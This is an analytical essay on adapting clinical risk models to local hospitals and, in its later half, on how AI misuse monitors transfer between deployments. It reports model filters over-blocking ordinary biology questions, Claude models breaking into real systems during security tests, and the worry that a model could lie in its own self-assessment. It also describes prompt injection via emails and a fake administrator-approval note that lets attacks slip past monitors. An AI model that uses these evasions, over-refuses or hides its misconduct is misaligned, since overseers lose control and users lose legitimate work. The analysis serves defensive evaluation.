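A model that has learned chance patterns in its development data tends to predict low risks that are too low and high risks that are too high. A value of b below 1 brings the predictions closer together. The calibration slope is the value of b that best fits the local data, and it equals 1 for a well-calibrated model. As long as b is positive, the adjustment doesn't change the order of patients by predicted risk.

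*A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* describes a case in which adjusting the intercept was not enough. A model for pneumonia in badly injured patients predicted an average risk of 6.4% in a Dutch group, but 10.6% of them developed pneumonia. The model had a good AUROC of 0.83, but its calibration slope was about 0.6. Shifting the intercept corrected the average but didn't change the slope. At that slope, the actual odds for patients with predicted risks of 1% and 50% differ about 16-fold, while the predicted odds differ 99-fold.

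### When the weights are wrong

Refitting re-estimates each coefficient separately. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives the coefficients of one fertility model after each kind of update. The intercept shift barely changed the intercept, from −0.995 to −0.983. Rescaling multiplied every coefficient by about 0.75. Refitting reduced the coefficient for injecting sperm directly into the egg, compared with standard IVF, from 0.216 to roughly zero, and nearly doubled the one for never having been pregnant. Rescaling could not have made both changes, because it multiplies all the coefficients by the same number.

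A hospital needs one of the more extensive adjustments if the model ranks its patients badly, because changing the threshold, intercept or slope won't improve the ranking. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a sepsis model trained on American intensive-care records had an AUROC of 0.84 on American patients and 0.67 on patients in Berlin. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since the Berlin records had no microbiology results and the researchers had to infer infection from courses of antibiotics.

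Retraining helps most when the predicted outcome is a decision made at the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models trained on data from many institutions did much worse at a single hospital, but models trained by the same method on that hospital's own data did very well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local protocols, and data from other hospitals contain little information about these.

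Building a new model may be no better than thoroughly updating an existing one. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* describes a hospital that adapted a model for predicting nausea after surgery by widening the definition of one predictor, adjusting the weights and adding a new predictor. The adapted model performed clearly better than the original on separate data. A newly built model ranked patients by risk about as well as the adapted one but was less well calibrated.

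### Three options at four NHS trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton compared light and heavy adjustments on the same patients in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (2022). They trained small neural networks to recognise COVID-19 from the blood tests and vital signs of emergency patients, one network at each of four NHS trusts (groups of English hospitals). They then tested each network at the other trusts in three ways: as supplied, with a threshold chosen on local data to catch 85% of cases, and fine-tuned on half of the local training data. The figures for these three options are averages over the networks from the other trusts. For comparison, they also tested each trust's own network, trained only on that trust's data.

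| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in the test | 2,012 | 384 | 91 | 29 |
| AUROC, as supplied or with a local threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trained only on local data | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Detection rate, as supplied | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Detection rate, local threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
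| Detection rate, fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that local customisation is crucial. They are right about the detection rate, since the supplied threshold would have missed a third of the cases at Portsmouth. But setting a new threshold raised the detection rate nearly as much as fine-tuning did, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.020. The new threshold also produced more false alarms than the supplied one.

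The "as supplied" networks probably benefited a little from local data too. Yang and colleagues assumed that a trust would not have the original developer's data processing, so they standardised each trust's measurements against that trust's own averages. This would correct for a laboratory whose readings all run high, for example.

Bedfordshire's results are too uncertain to compare the methods there. The test included 29 cases, so missing one more would lower the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

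### Few events and many coefficients

The amount of data an update needs depends mainly on how many numbers the hospital has to estimate and how many events it has to estimate them from. Estimating only the intercept takes few events. Suppose the hospital in the example above has records of 400 patients. The model predicted 40 events among them, but only 20 occurred. The estimated shift in the intercept is −0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −1.2 to −0.3. The hospital can be fairly sure that the model overestimates risk, though not by exactly how much.

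Refitting 15 coefficients on the same 20 events would overfit the model, meaning that it would match chance patterns in those data and predict badly for the next patients. For example, if three of the 20 patients happened to be smokers with kidney disease, the new coefficients would reflect that coincidence as though it held for patients in general.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, measured the damage using a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant, built on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009. They updated the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The study looked at changes between years rather than between hospitals, but the statistical problem is the same.

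| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | AUROC, using one quarter's data | Slope, using one quarter's data | AUROC, using two years' data | Slope, using two years' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
| All coefficients | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

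With 60 deaths, refitting ranked patients worse than never updating the model, and the slope of 0.02 means its predictions were far too extreme. With two years of data, or about 480 deaths, refitting ranked patients about as well as the original model, but it never did better than the simple intercept shift. (The intercept shift changes the AUROC slightly in the table because Schnellinger and colleagues pooled all the quarters, and each quarter had its own shift.) The original model was weak, with an AUROC near 0.6, and refitting a model with stronger predictors might do less harm.

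Updating the intercept worked well here partly because the most visible change was in the baseline, with mortality falling from 17.8% to 13.2%. This pattern seems to be common. Van Calster and colleagues observe that calibration usually varies more between places and times than discrimination does. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found the same for a lung-disease model across regions and periods, and that recalibration generally did no harm even where the model may not have needed it.

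A hospital can also use statistical tests to choose the update. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure, which first tests whether a fully refitted model fits the local data significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, the hospital keeps the original. Otherwise, the hospital compares the refitted model with the intercept shift, then with the shift and rescaling, and uses the first that fits about as well. If neither does, it uses the refitted model.

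This protects less well than it should when data are scarce. In the lung-transplant study, the procedure updated the model 12 times, each time using a single quarter of data, and five of those updates were full refits. Its AUROC was 0.575 and its slope was 0.12, both much worse than with the intercept shift. When each update used two quarters of data, the AUROC rose to 0.601 and the slope to 0.77.

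Two other methods make refitting safer. Shrinkage pulls the new coefficients back from extreme values, and Bayesian updating starts with the original coefficients and gives local data more weight as they accumulate. Binuya and colleagues report that Bayesian methods can work at any sample size. They found no guidance on updating more complex models such as deep neural networks. A hospital can still apply the intercept and slope formulas to such a model, because the formulas use only its predicted risks.

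### How many cases does a check need?

Hospitals also need data to check a model, whether or not they adjust it. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of various sizes and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. The usual rule of thumb is 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, normally the patients who had the event. If 5% of patients have the event, a hospital needs 2,000 to 4,000 patients. The 52 real dangerous actions that Anthropic had for testing auto mode would fall well short of the 100-event minimum.

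Riley, Snell and colleagues consider this rule only a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024). They simulated repeated checks of a COVID-19 model, set up so that the model was perfectly calibrated. Each check used 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the apparent event rate ranged from 0% to about 30%. A hospital that ran one such check could easily conclude that a perfectly calibrated model was miscalibrated and adjust it unnecessarily.

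Riley and colleagues therefore calculate the sample from the precision that the hospital wants. For the same COVID-19 model, where 43% of patients were expected to deteriorate, they arrive at:

- 347 patients (149 events) for the AUROC
- 423 patients (182 events) for the ratio of observed to predicted events
- 949 patients (408 events) for the calibration slope

Checking how well the model ranks patients by risk thus takes far less data than checking whether its risk estimates are accurate across their whole range. These figures apply to one model and one set of targets, and Riley and colleagues do not say how much data an update needs.

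### Training on other hospitals' data

If one hospital has too few events, developers can train a model on the records of many. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, using four collections of intensive-care data from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, covering 334,812 stays. They trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. When they applied a network trained on one source to another, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.2.

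Networks trained on pooled data from three sources usually did about as well on the fourth as the best network trained on only one of the three. This is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which single source would suit it best. However, the pooled networks often overestimated risk, so they still needed local recalibration. They also predicted less well in some cases. For kidney injury at the Swiss hospital, the pooled network had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with about 0.83 for a network trained there. Five training methods designed to help models transfer did not consistently beat simple pooling.

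Rockenschaub and colleagues also show that a model can perform as well on a new data source as on its original one and still do worse than a model trained on the new source. Their sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.749 on the source where they trained it and 0.769 on another, but a model trained on the second source reached 0.824 there. They recommend reporting this local figure alongside the external one whenever there are enough data to train a local model.

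Pooling data from two hospitals helped less in Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a study of 44,837 patients in three Dutch intensive-care units. The models predict whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. When tested at the academic hospital, the model trained there had an AUROC of 0.765. The models trained at the other two hospitals had AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.705, and a model trained on data from both had 0.711.

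The academic hospital also shows where a single intercept shift fails. The pooled model predicted an average risk of 8.1% there, but the actual rate was 5.9%. Nearly all of the error came from heart-surgery patients, for whom the model predicted 6.8% and the actual rate was 2.2%. For everyone else, it predicted 9.3% and the actual rate was 9.2%. A shift that corrected the overall average would lower the predicted risk for heart-surgery patients to around 5%, more than double their actual rate, and for the others to around 7%, which is too low. The hospital would need a separate correction for each group, and enough events in each group to estimate it.

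Adding other hospitals' data can even make predictions worse. *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* compared eight training strategies for predicting death from COVID-19 at 18 Brazilian hospitals. Training on the hospital's own patients worked best at 11 of them, and adding patients from other regions slightly reduced performance. The local datasets were modest, averaging about 470 patients, though death was a common outcome, with an average of about 130 per hospital. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* likewise found that outside data help only when local data are scarce or missing. It recommends simple local models for hospitals with little data, because complex ones tend to overfit to local patterns.

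### Shared weights, regional baselines

SCORE2 is a European model of heart-attack and stroke risk. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration, 2021) estimated the model's weights for age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol once, from 677,684 people in 45 studies. The data included 30,121 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, enough to estimate the weights far more precisely than any one hospital could.

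They then adjusted the baseline for four groups of countries, from low to very high cardiovascular mortality. They took each country's published death rates, converted them into rates of fatal and non-fatal disease using registries and studies covering 10.8 million people, and combined the results with average levels of each risk factor. This meant they did not need patient records from every country. A 50-year-old male smoker with the same blood pressure and cholesterol has a ten-year risk of 5.9% in the low-risk countries and 14.0% in the very-high-risk ones.

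In 25 further studies with 1.1 million participants, the model's concordance index (the equivalent of the AUROC for this kind of data) ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, so the shared weights ranked people moderately well to well. There is less evidence for the regional baselines. The working group compared predicted rates with national registries in five countries, all in the low- and moderate-risk groups, and did not check the regions with the highest predicted risks in the same way.

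Four regions may also be too coarse. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that nobody has settled how small an area a local correction should cover, and that patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris. Corrections for smaller regions would fit their patients better, but each would be less certain because it would be based on fewer events.

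### Options for a small hospital

A hospital with 20 or 30 events a year should probably adjust only the threshold or the intercept and leave the coefficients unchanged. It can start with the model as supplied and correct it as cases accumulate, as Yang and colleagues suggest for a new disease. For validation, Riley and colleagues suggest combining records from several hospitals. This gives a more precise estimate of how well the model performs across the group, but the estimate may be wrong for a hospital that differs from the rest.

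Small hospitals could also share the correction itself. *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk* describes SMART2, a model for people who already have cardiovascular disease. The model's baseline is shifted by one constant for each region. The constant for the low-risk region came from data on 240,443 patients. For regions without such a large and representative source, the researchers averaged the constants from several smaller studies where they had them. Similar small hospitals could average their constants in the same way, and each could give more weight to its own as it collects more data.

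A hospital can make only some adjustments itself. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that a hospital cannot fine-tune a commercial model on its own, because only the manufacturer has the necessary technical access and the change may affect the product's certification. Several of them work for a company that makes such products, but the practical obstacle is real. A hospital can still work out a threshold, an intercept or a slope from the model's scores and its own patient records, without access to the model's internals.

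## Does an AI monitor that works in one deployment work in another?

The case for a universal monitor is strongest for harms that look the same everywhere. A request for help making a nerve agent reads much the same in a bank's chatbot as in a coding agent, and neither deployment has a rule that permits it. Such requests are also rare, so one company might wait years to see its first. The developer of the underlying model can collect examples from all its customers, much as the SCORE2 working group estimated its model's weights from 45 studies, and any improvement it makes to the monitor benefits every customer.

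A large developer can also pay for tests that most of its customers could not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the system Anthropic uses to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. None found an attack that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's, though an attack that worked on seven would not have counted. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

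The system described in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* works in two stages, like auto mode. An activation probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The whole system adds about 1% to the compute used. Google DeepMind published its paper on probes for Gemini in the same month, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that the two companies independently arrived at very similar designs.

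A monitor can apply to every deployment without covering every harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at the same time, each of which detects one kind of harm.

### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a monitor with a much wider scope, in which Claude assesses its own conversations (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether there is a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, what priority the conversation should have for human review and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

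This takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory, in the KV cache. Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few words. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%. Some systems in which a separate model rereads the conversation and a long set of safety rules use nearly a quarter of the computing power.

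Anthropic trained Claude for this in two steps. First, a stronger teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the text of the assessments, so it did not learn to imitate the harmful messages. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for a valid format, for the right verdict, category, subcategory and refusal status, and for a priority score close to the teacher's.

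On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. More capable models did better. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at that false-alarm rate and the largest 96%. (The comparison presumably used different conversations from the ones behind Fable 5's 78%.)

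In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the monitor's training data, then tested Claude on the missing kind of harm. The detection rate hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or more. Claude had no doubt read a great deal about fraud and hacking before it was trained as a monitor, but the result still suggests that a capable general model can recognise kinds of misuse it was not trained to flag.

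Anthropic stores self-assessment results out of the user's sight instead of using them to block replies. In a test, real-time blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell from a block which message to reword. The system groups the results by organisation every night, and the safety team investigates accounts with several high-priority flags in a day. One investigation traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer, which a monitor under that customer's control would have done little to expose. Anthropic reported the violations to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

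Administrators can also adjust the system for local differences by changing the policy, while the weights stay the same for everyone. If a company is doing authorised research on weaknesses in a particular piece of software, an administrator can say so in the assessment instruction. Claude then stops flagging work on that target but continues to flag attacks on others.

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that a prompt that got Claude to give a harmful answer may still influence Claude when it assesses the conversation. There is some evidence that a model can recognize a harmful question even when it fails to refuse it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that language models often answer questions they correctly identify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for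 Mistral Large. But in self-assessment the attacker's prompt is still part of the text Claude is judging, so O'Shei's worry seems reasonable. Self-assessment is even weaker against misbehavior by Claude itself, because a model that deceived its user in the answer could also lie in the assessment, as 凤凰网 points out.

### What agreement with another classifier proves

Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. This is good evidence that running a low-compute check on every conversation can reproduce most of the results of a check that uses much more compute. It is weaker evidence about how much misuse Anthropic catches, because nobody knows exactly how many harmful conversations the stronger classifier missed.

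Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. If it misses all of the other 200, its true detection rate is 62%, and if it catches them all, the rate is 82%. The lower end is more likely if the two tend to miss the same conversations, and self-assessment does inherit its teacher's blind spots.

Errors by the stronger classifier can also make self-assessment look worse than it is. If the stronger classifier wrongly flags a harmless conversation and self-assessment doesn't, that counts as a miss. If the stronger classifier overlooks real misuse that self-assessment flags, the correct flag counts as a false alarm. This second error must happen sometimes, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Those discoveries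 don't depend on agreement with another classifier, but they don't show what share of misuse self-assessment detects.

Epic's first sepsis model likewise appeared more accurate when judged against billing codes than against clinical criteria. For an AI monitor, careful human review of a random sample, including conversations that neither classifier flagged, would serve as the clinical criteria. Because misuse is rare, reviewers would have to read a great many harmless conversations to find a few missed cases.

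The figures also describe Claude's traffic as a whole. Like the COVID-19 mortality model's pooled AUROC, a 78% detection rate over all conversations could hide a much lower rate at a company whose users do something unusual.

### Guard models outside their usual tests

Independent tests of specialised guard products have been less encouraging. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia and colleagues, July 2025) tested products on the market against 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. The products recognised some known jailbreaks, but their detection rates were sometimes close to zero when a user asked a harmful question directly or wrote it in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. General language models did far better when asked only whether the question was harmful, so the paper attributes the failures to the products' limited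 understanding of meaning. Newer guard models that read a written policy may do better.

Agents add another difficulty because the harmful instruction may not come from the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address.

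AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for this kind of attack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack) and combines them with tasks that an attacker wants done. In its strongest attack, the hidden text is written to look like a message from the user.

*What Can Be Enforced?* tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on two sets of examples and found that it caught 85% of the violations in the first and 54% in the second. The first set was a hand-picked collection of 60 tool calls, the commands an agent uses to send an email, move money or edit a file. The second came from AgentDojo and consisted of 97 user tasks, which counted as harmless, and 35 attackers' goals. With only 35 attacks, the true detection rate on the second set could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%, but even 70% is well below 85%.

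The same problem affected other monitors. A general language model with 32 billion parameters had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998 on the hand-picked tool calls, but on AgentDojo, the AUROCs of 23 models ranged from 0.660 to 0.858.

The comparison overstates how badly these monitors would do at a real company. On AgentDojo, they received only the instruction, with no record of who had given it or what the agent had done so far. The same sentence telling an agent to send money to a certain account could be a routine request from the account holder or an attack in a stranger's email, so no monitor can reliably tell which it is from the sentence alone.

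*What Can Be Enforced?* used 123 pairs of cases to test whether monitors can use the source of an instruction to judge risk. The action and text were identical within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other, unauthorised case. A monitor that didn't use the source would rank the unauthorised case as riskier half the time. A model with 3 billion parameters did so 56% of the time, and one with 7 billion 97% of the time. So a fairly small model can use this information if somebody supplies it, but a very small one barely can.

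A live trial was less favorable to the larger of those two models. Ray, who wrote the paper, ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a monitor and again with each model as the monitor. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of episodes without a monitor, 3.2% with the larger model and 0.4% with the smaller one. The larger model blocked 12% of the agent's actions, and the smaller one blocked 78%.

In the trial, some attacks succeeded only when a monitor was present, because blocking one action changes what the agent does next. Companies that test a monitor silently on old sessions, as hospitals do with sepsis models, will miss this effect.

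### Judging the action instead of the text

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts to test whether one monitor could handle two very different threats. Some transcripts contain prompt injections from AgentDojo. Others contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful project into requests, typically about seven, that each look innocent. A harder version mixes in unrelated harmless requests.

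The 17 monitor configurations fell broadly into two groups. Content-framed monitors score the text of the conversation, for instance by estimating the chance that the incoming messages have a harmful goal. Action-framed monitors score the agent's actions. The action-framed monitors had an AUROC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injections. The content-framed monitors had an AUROC of 0.52 on prompt injections, which is hardly better than chance.

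The benchmark's design explains much of that failure. Pramod and colleagues took each AgentDojo run up to the point where the agent reads the hidden instruction, then had a language model write several endings. In the harmful versions the agent obeys the instruction, and in the harmless version it refuses and finishes the user's task. Every version contains the attacker's text. A content-framed monitor might detect that text every time and still score no better than chance, because a flag on the harmless version counts as a false alarm.

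Whether that is fair depends on what the company wants. A security team may well want to hear about an attack that the agent resisted. But for a monitor that stops the agent's work, the benchmark's definition makes more sense. The benchmark's results also suggest that monitors transfer better between threats if they judge actions, such as leaking a password file, which is harmful whether the idea came from the user or from an email.

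The AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99 are probably too high. One language model, Gemma 4, wrote the endings of all the prompt-injection transcripts and the agent's side of the decomposition transcripts, so the harmful behavior may look more uniform than it would across real agents. The AUROCs also don't measure when the monitor raises an alarm. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be raised without evidence, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late to prevent the harm.

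When only first alarms inside the window counted, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks. The same scores can be good enough for a team that reviews misuse overnight, as Anthropic does, because late alarms would still help it, but useless for a company that relies on its monitor to stop a theft.

### Why transfer fails, and what a new threshold can repair

Moving a monitor to a new deployment can change the harms it has to catch, the harmless traffic around them, or the information it receives. A company will probably notice any of these changes first as a worse detection rate or false-alarm rate, but each has a different remedy.

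| What changes | Example | Can a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | Prompt injection, for a guard model with no such category | Rarely |
| The harmless traffic | Routine biology questions at a research institute | Often, if harmful requests still score higher |
| The information format | The agent's reasoning present or absent | Only if the ranking survives |

The older guard models that Pramod and colleagues tested score text against a fixed list of harms that doesn't include prompt injection. Such a model may give a bank transfer caused by prompt injection the same low score as an ordinary one. If so, no threshold can separate the two, and someone has to rewrite the policy, retrain the model or use a more capable one. The fraud experiment with self-assessment suggests that a more capable model can work without any new examples.

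Errors caused by changes in harmless traffic are easier to fix. Suppose a monitor scores requests from 0 to 100, with office questions scoring around 10 and requests for help with weapons around 90. A threshold of 40 works well in an office. At a biology institute, ordinary questions about viruses might score around 50, and the same threshold would flag nearly all of them. Raising it to 70 would remove those false alarms and still catch the dangerous requests. But if some legitimate research requests score around 90, the institute has to choose between false alarms and misses, and needs a monitor that can tell legitimate research from dangerous requests.

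Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 have misfired on biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model. Anthropic later fixed that case. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a disease-modelling researcher whose coding sessions triggered the switch essentially every time, although the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. In his example he had typed only "hello!", so his message cannot explain the switch. This is one user's report and the cause is unclear, but the overall rate was far from the rate in his sessions.

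A developer has good reason not to hand over control of the threshold in such cases. Raising the threshold at a biology institute would also let through more dangerous requests, which could plausibly come from such a place. An allowance for named projects, like the one in self-assessment, is less risky.

The format of the information a monitor receives can matter as much as its content. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Evaluators had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that one monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had apparently misled the monitor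 as well as the model. A company that tested this monitor on actions alone and then ran it on full transcripts would have caught far fewer of these actions than its test suggested.

A new threshold corrects for a change of format if the change moves all the scores in the same direction, for example if longer transcripts get higher scores. It can't restore missing information, such as who gave an instruction, and it does little if the format gives attackers a place to write. *What Can Be Enforced?* added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval to each of the 35 AgentDojo attacks. At a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested. Scores for the disguised attacks fell into the range of harmless tasks, so a threshold low enough to catch them all would block nearly everything.

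Even without disguised attacks, a local threshold can block many harmless tasks when a monitor ranks cases badly. On the hand-picked tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model with a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of violations blocked 3% of harmless actions. With the same target on AgentDojo, a 9-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.81 blocked 78% of harmless tasks. This was partly because each threshold was based on only about 17 attacks, so the method had to set it at the score of the least suspicious one. When the target was to miss at most 5%, 17 attacks were too few to support any threshold, and the method blocked everything.

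A company can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate from its own logs, because nearly everything in them is harmless. But the logs contain few attacks or none, so the company cannot use them to tell whether the monitor would miss one.

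## How is an AI monitor tuned to one deployment, and what can tuning not supply?

A company can fit a monitor to its own deployment by writing rules for a guard model, setting the threshold on its own traffic, or retraining the monitor on its own examples. Hospitals can adjust a risk model's threshold or retrain it in much the same way. Writing rules has no real medical equivalent, because a hospital can't change what a sepsis model predicts by editing text.

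### Writing local rules

OpenAI suggests using guard models that take a written policy as input when developers lack the examples to train a classifier for each risk. The developer writes down what counts as a violation and what doesn't, with a few examples, then runs the guard on labelled cases, reads the mistakes and edits the policy.

Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, followed these steps to build a filter that stops programmers from including passwords, personal data or confidential plans in prompts to a coding agent. Its policy has 106 lines, and refining the first draft took about 15 minutes. The most useful addition was a rule about Korean confidentiality markings, since the filter was meant for teams that work in Korean and English. With gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the guard model, the filter caught 96.5% of the sensitive prompts in a test of 927, with a false-alarm rate of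 3.0%. With a one-line instruction instead of the policy, it caught 60.1%.

The 15 minutes don't include preparing the 856 labelled prompts that Park and colleagues set aside for writing and refining the policy. All the prompts were synthetic, so the error rates on a real company's traffic may differ. The policy also worked less well with other models. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same policy, caught 64.1% of the sensitive prompts and flagged 14.7% of the harmless ones. A company that switches guard models therefore has to test its policy again.

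Larger tests suggest that guard models still make many mistakes with complicated policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI model. The measure is strict because a model reads several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if it gives the right label under all of them. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 47%.

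In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested which features of a policy make it hard for models to apply. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule the conversation broke. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next have about 29, including exceptions and conditions, and the hardest have about 33, written in invented terminology that a model has to learn from the policy.

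| Share of cases with exactly the right set of broken rules | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A monitor doesn't need a perfect list of broken rules to raise an alarm, so these figures understate how useful the models would be. But the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a reason not to give a guard model a long company handbook full of exceptions. Checking one rule at a time recovers most of the loss, but it requires many more calls to the model, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule, as the benchmark's designers did.

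A guard model's published accuracy may also depend on whose policies the test used. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, released a guard for user-written policies together with a test set, DynaBench. Feng and colleagues later did the same with AdaGuard and a test set called AdaptiveSafety, and ran several models on both:

| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
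|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did 13 to 16 percentage points better on their own developers' test set. Some of this gap probably comes from the subject matter, because AdaptiveSafety includes agents' actions while DynaBench covers conversations. A company's policy may differ from those in both test sets, and Feng and colleagues advise assessing a guard under the policies of the application where it will run.

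Pasting local rules into a guard that wasn't trained to follow them does very little. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a fixed list of harms. When Feng and colleagues gave it each policy as extra context, it scored barely above the roughly 50% expected from guessing and caught only 2% of the violations in DynaBench.

### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A company can choose a threshold by scoring a sample of its harmless traffic and finding the score that only, say, 1% of the sample exceeds. The actual false-alarm rate may be higher, either because the sample was unrepresentative by chance or because later traffic is different. Small errors matter when there are many cases. In an example from *ConformalGuard* (2026), a phishing filter sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day at a 1% false-alarm rate and 750 at 1.5%.

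A larger sample protects against bad luck, and a short calculation gives the minimum size. Suppose the company scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so that only a higher score triggers an alarm. It wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. Imagine the score that a share α of all harmless cases would exceed. The company's threshold is too low only if all m cases in its sample happened to fall below that score. Each case does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do so with probability (1 − α)^m. If the company accepts a probability δ of ending up with too low a threshold, it needs

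(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

With δ = 5%, the minimum sizes are:

| Allowed false-alarm rate (α) | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Certifying a low false-alarm rate α takes about 3/α cases. The system Anthropic uses against jailbreaks refuses 0.05% of production traffic, and certifying a rate that low would take about 6,000 cases.

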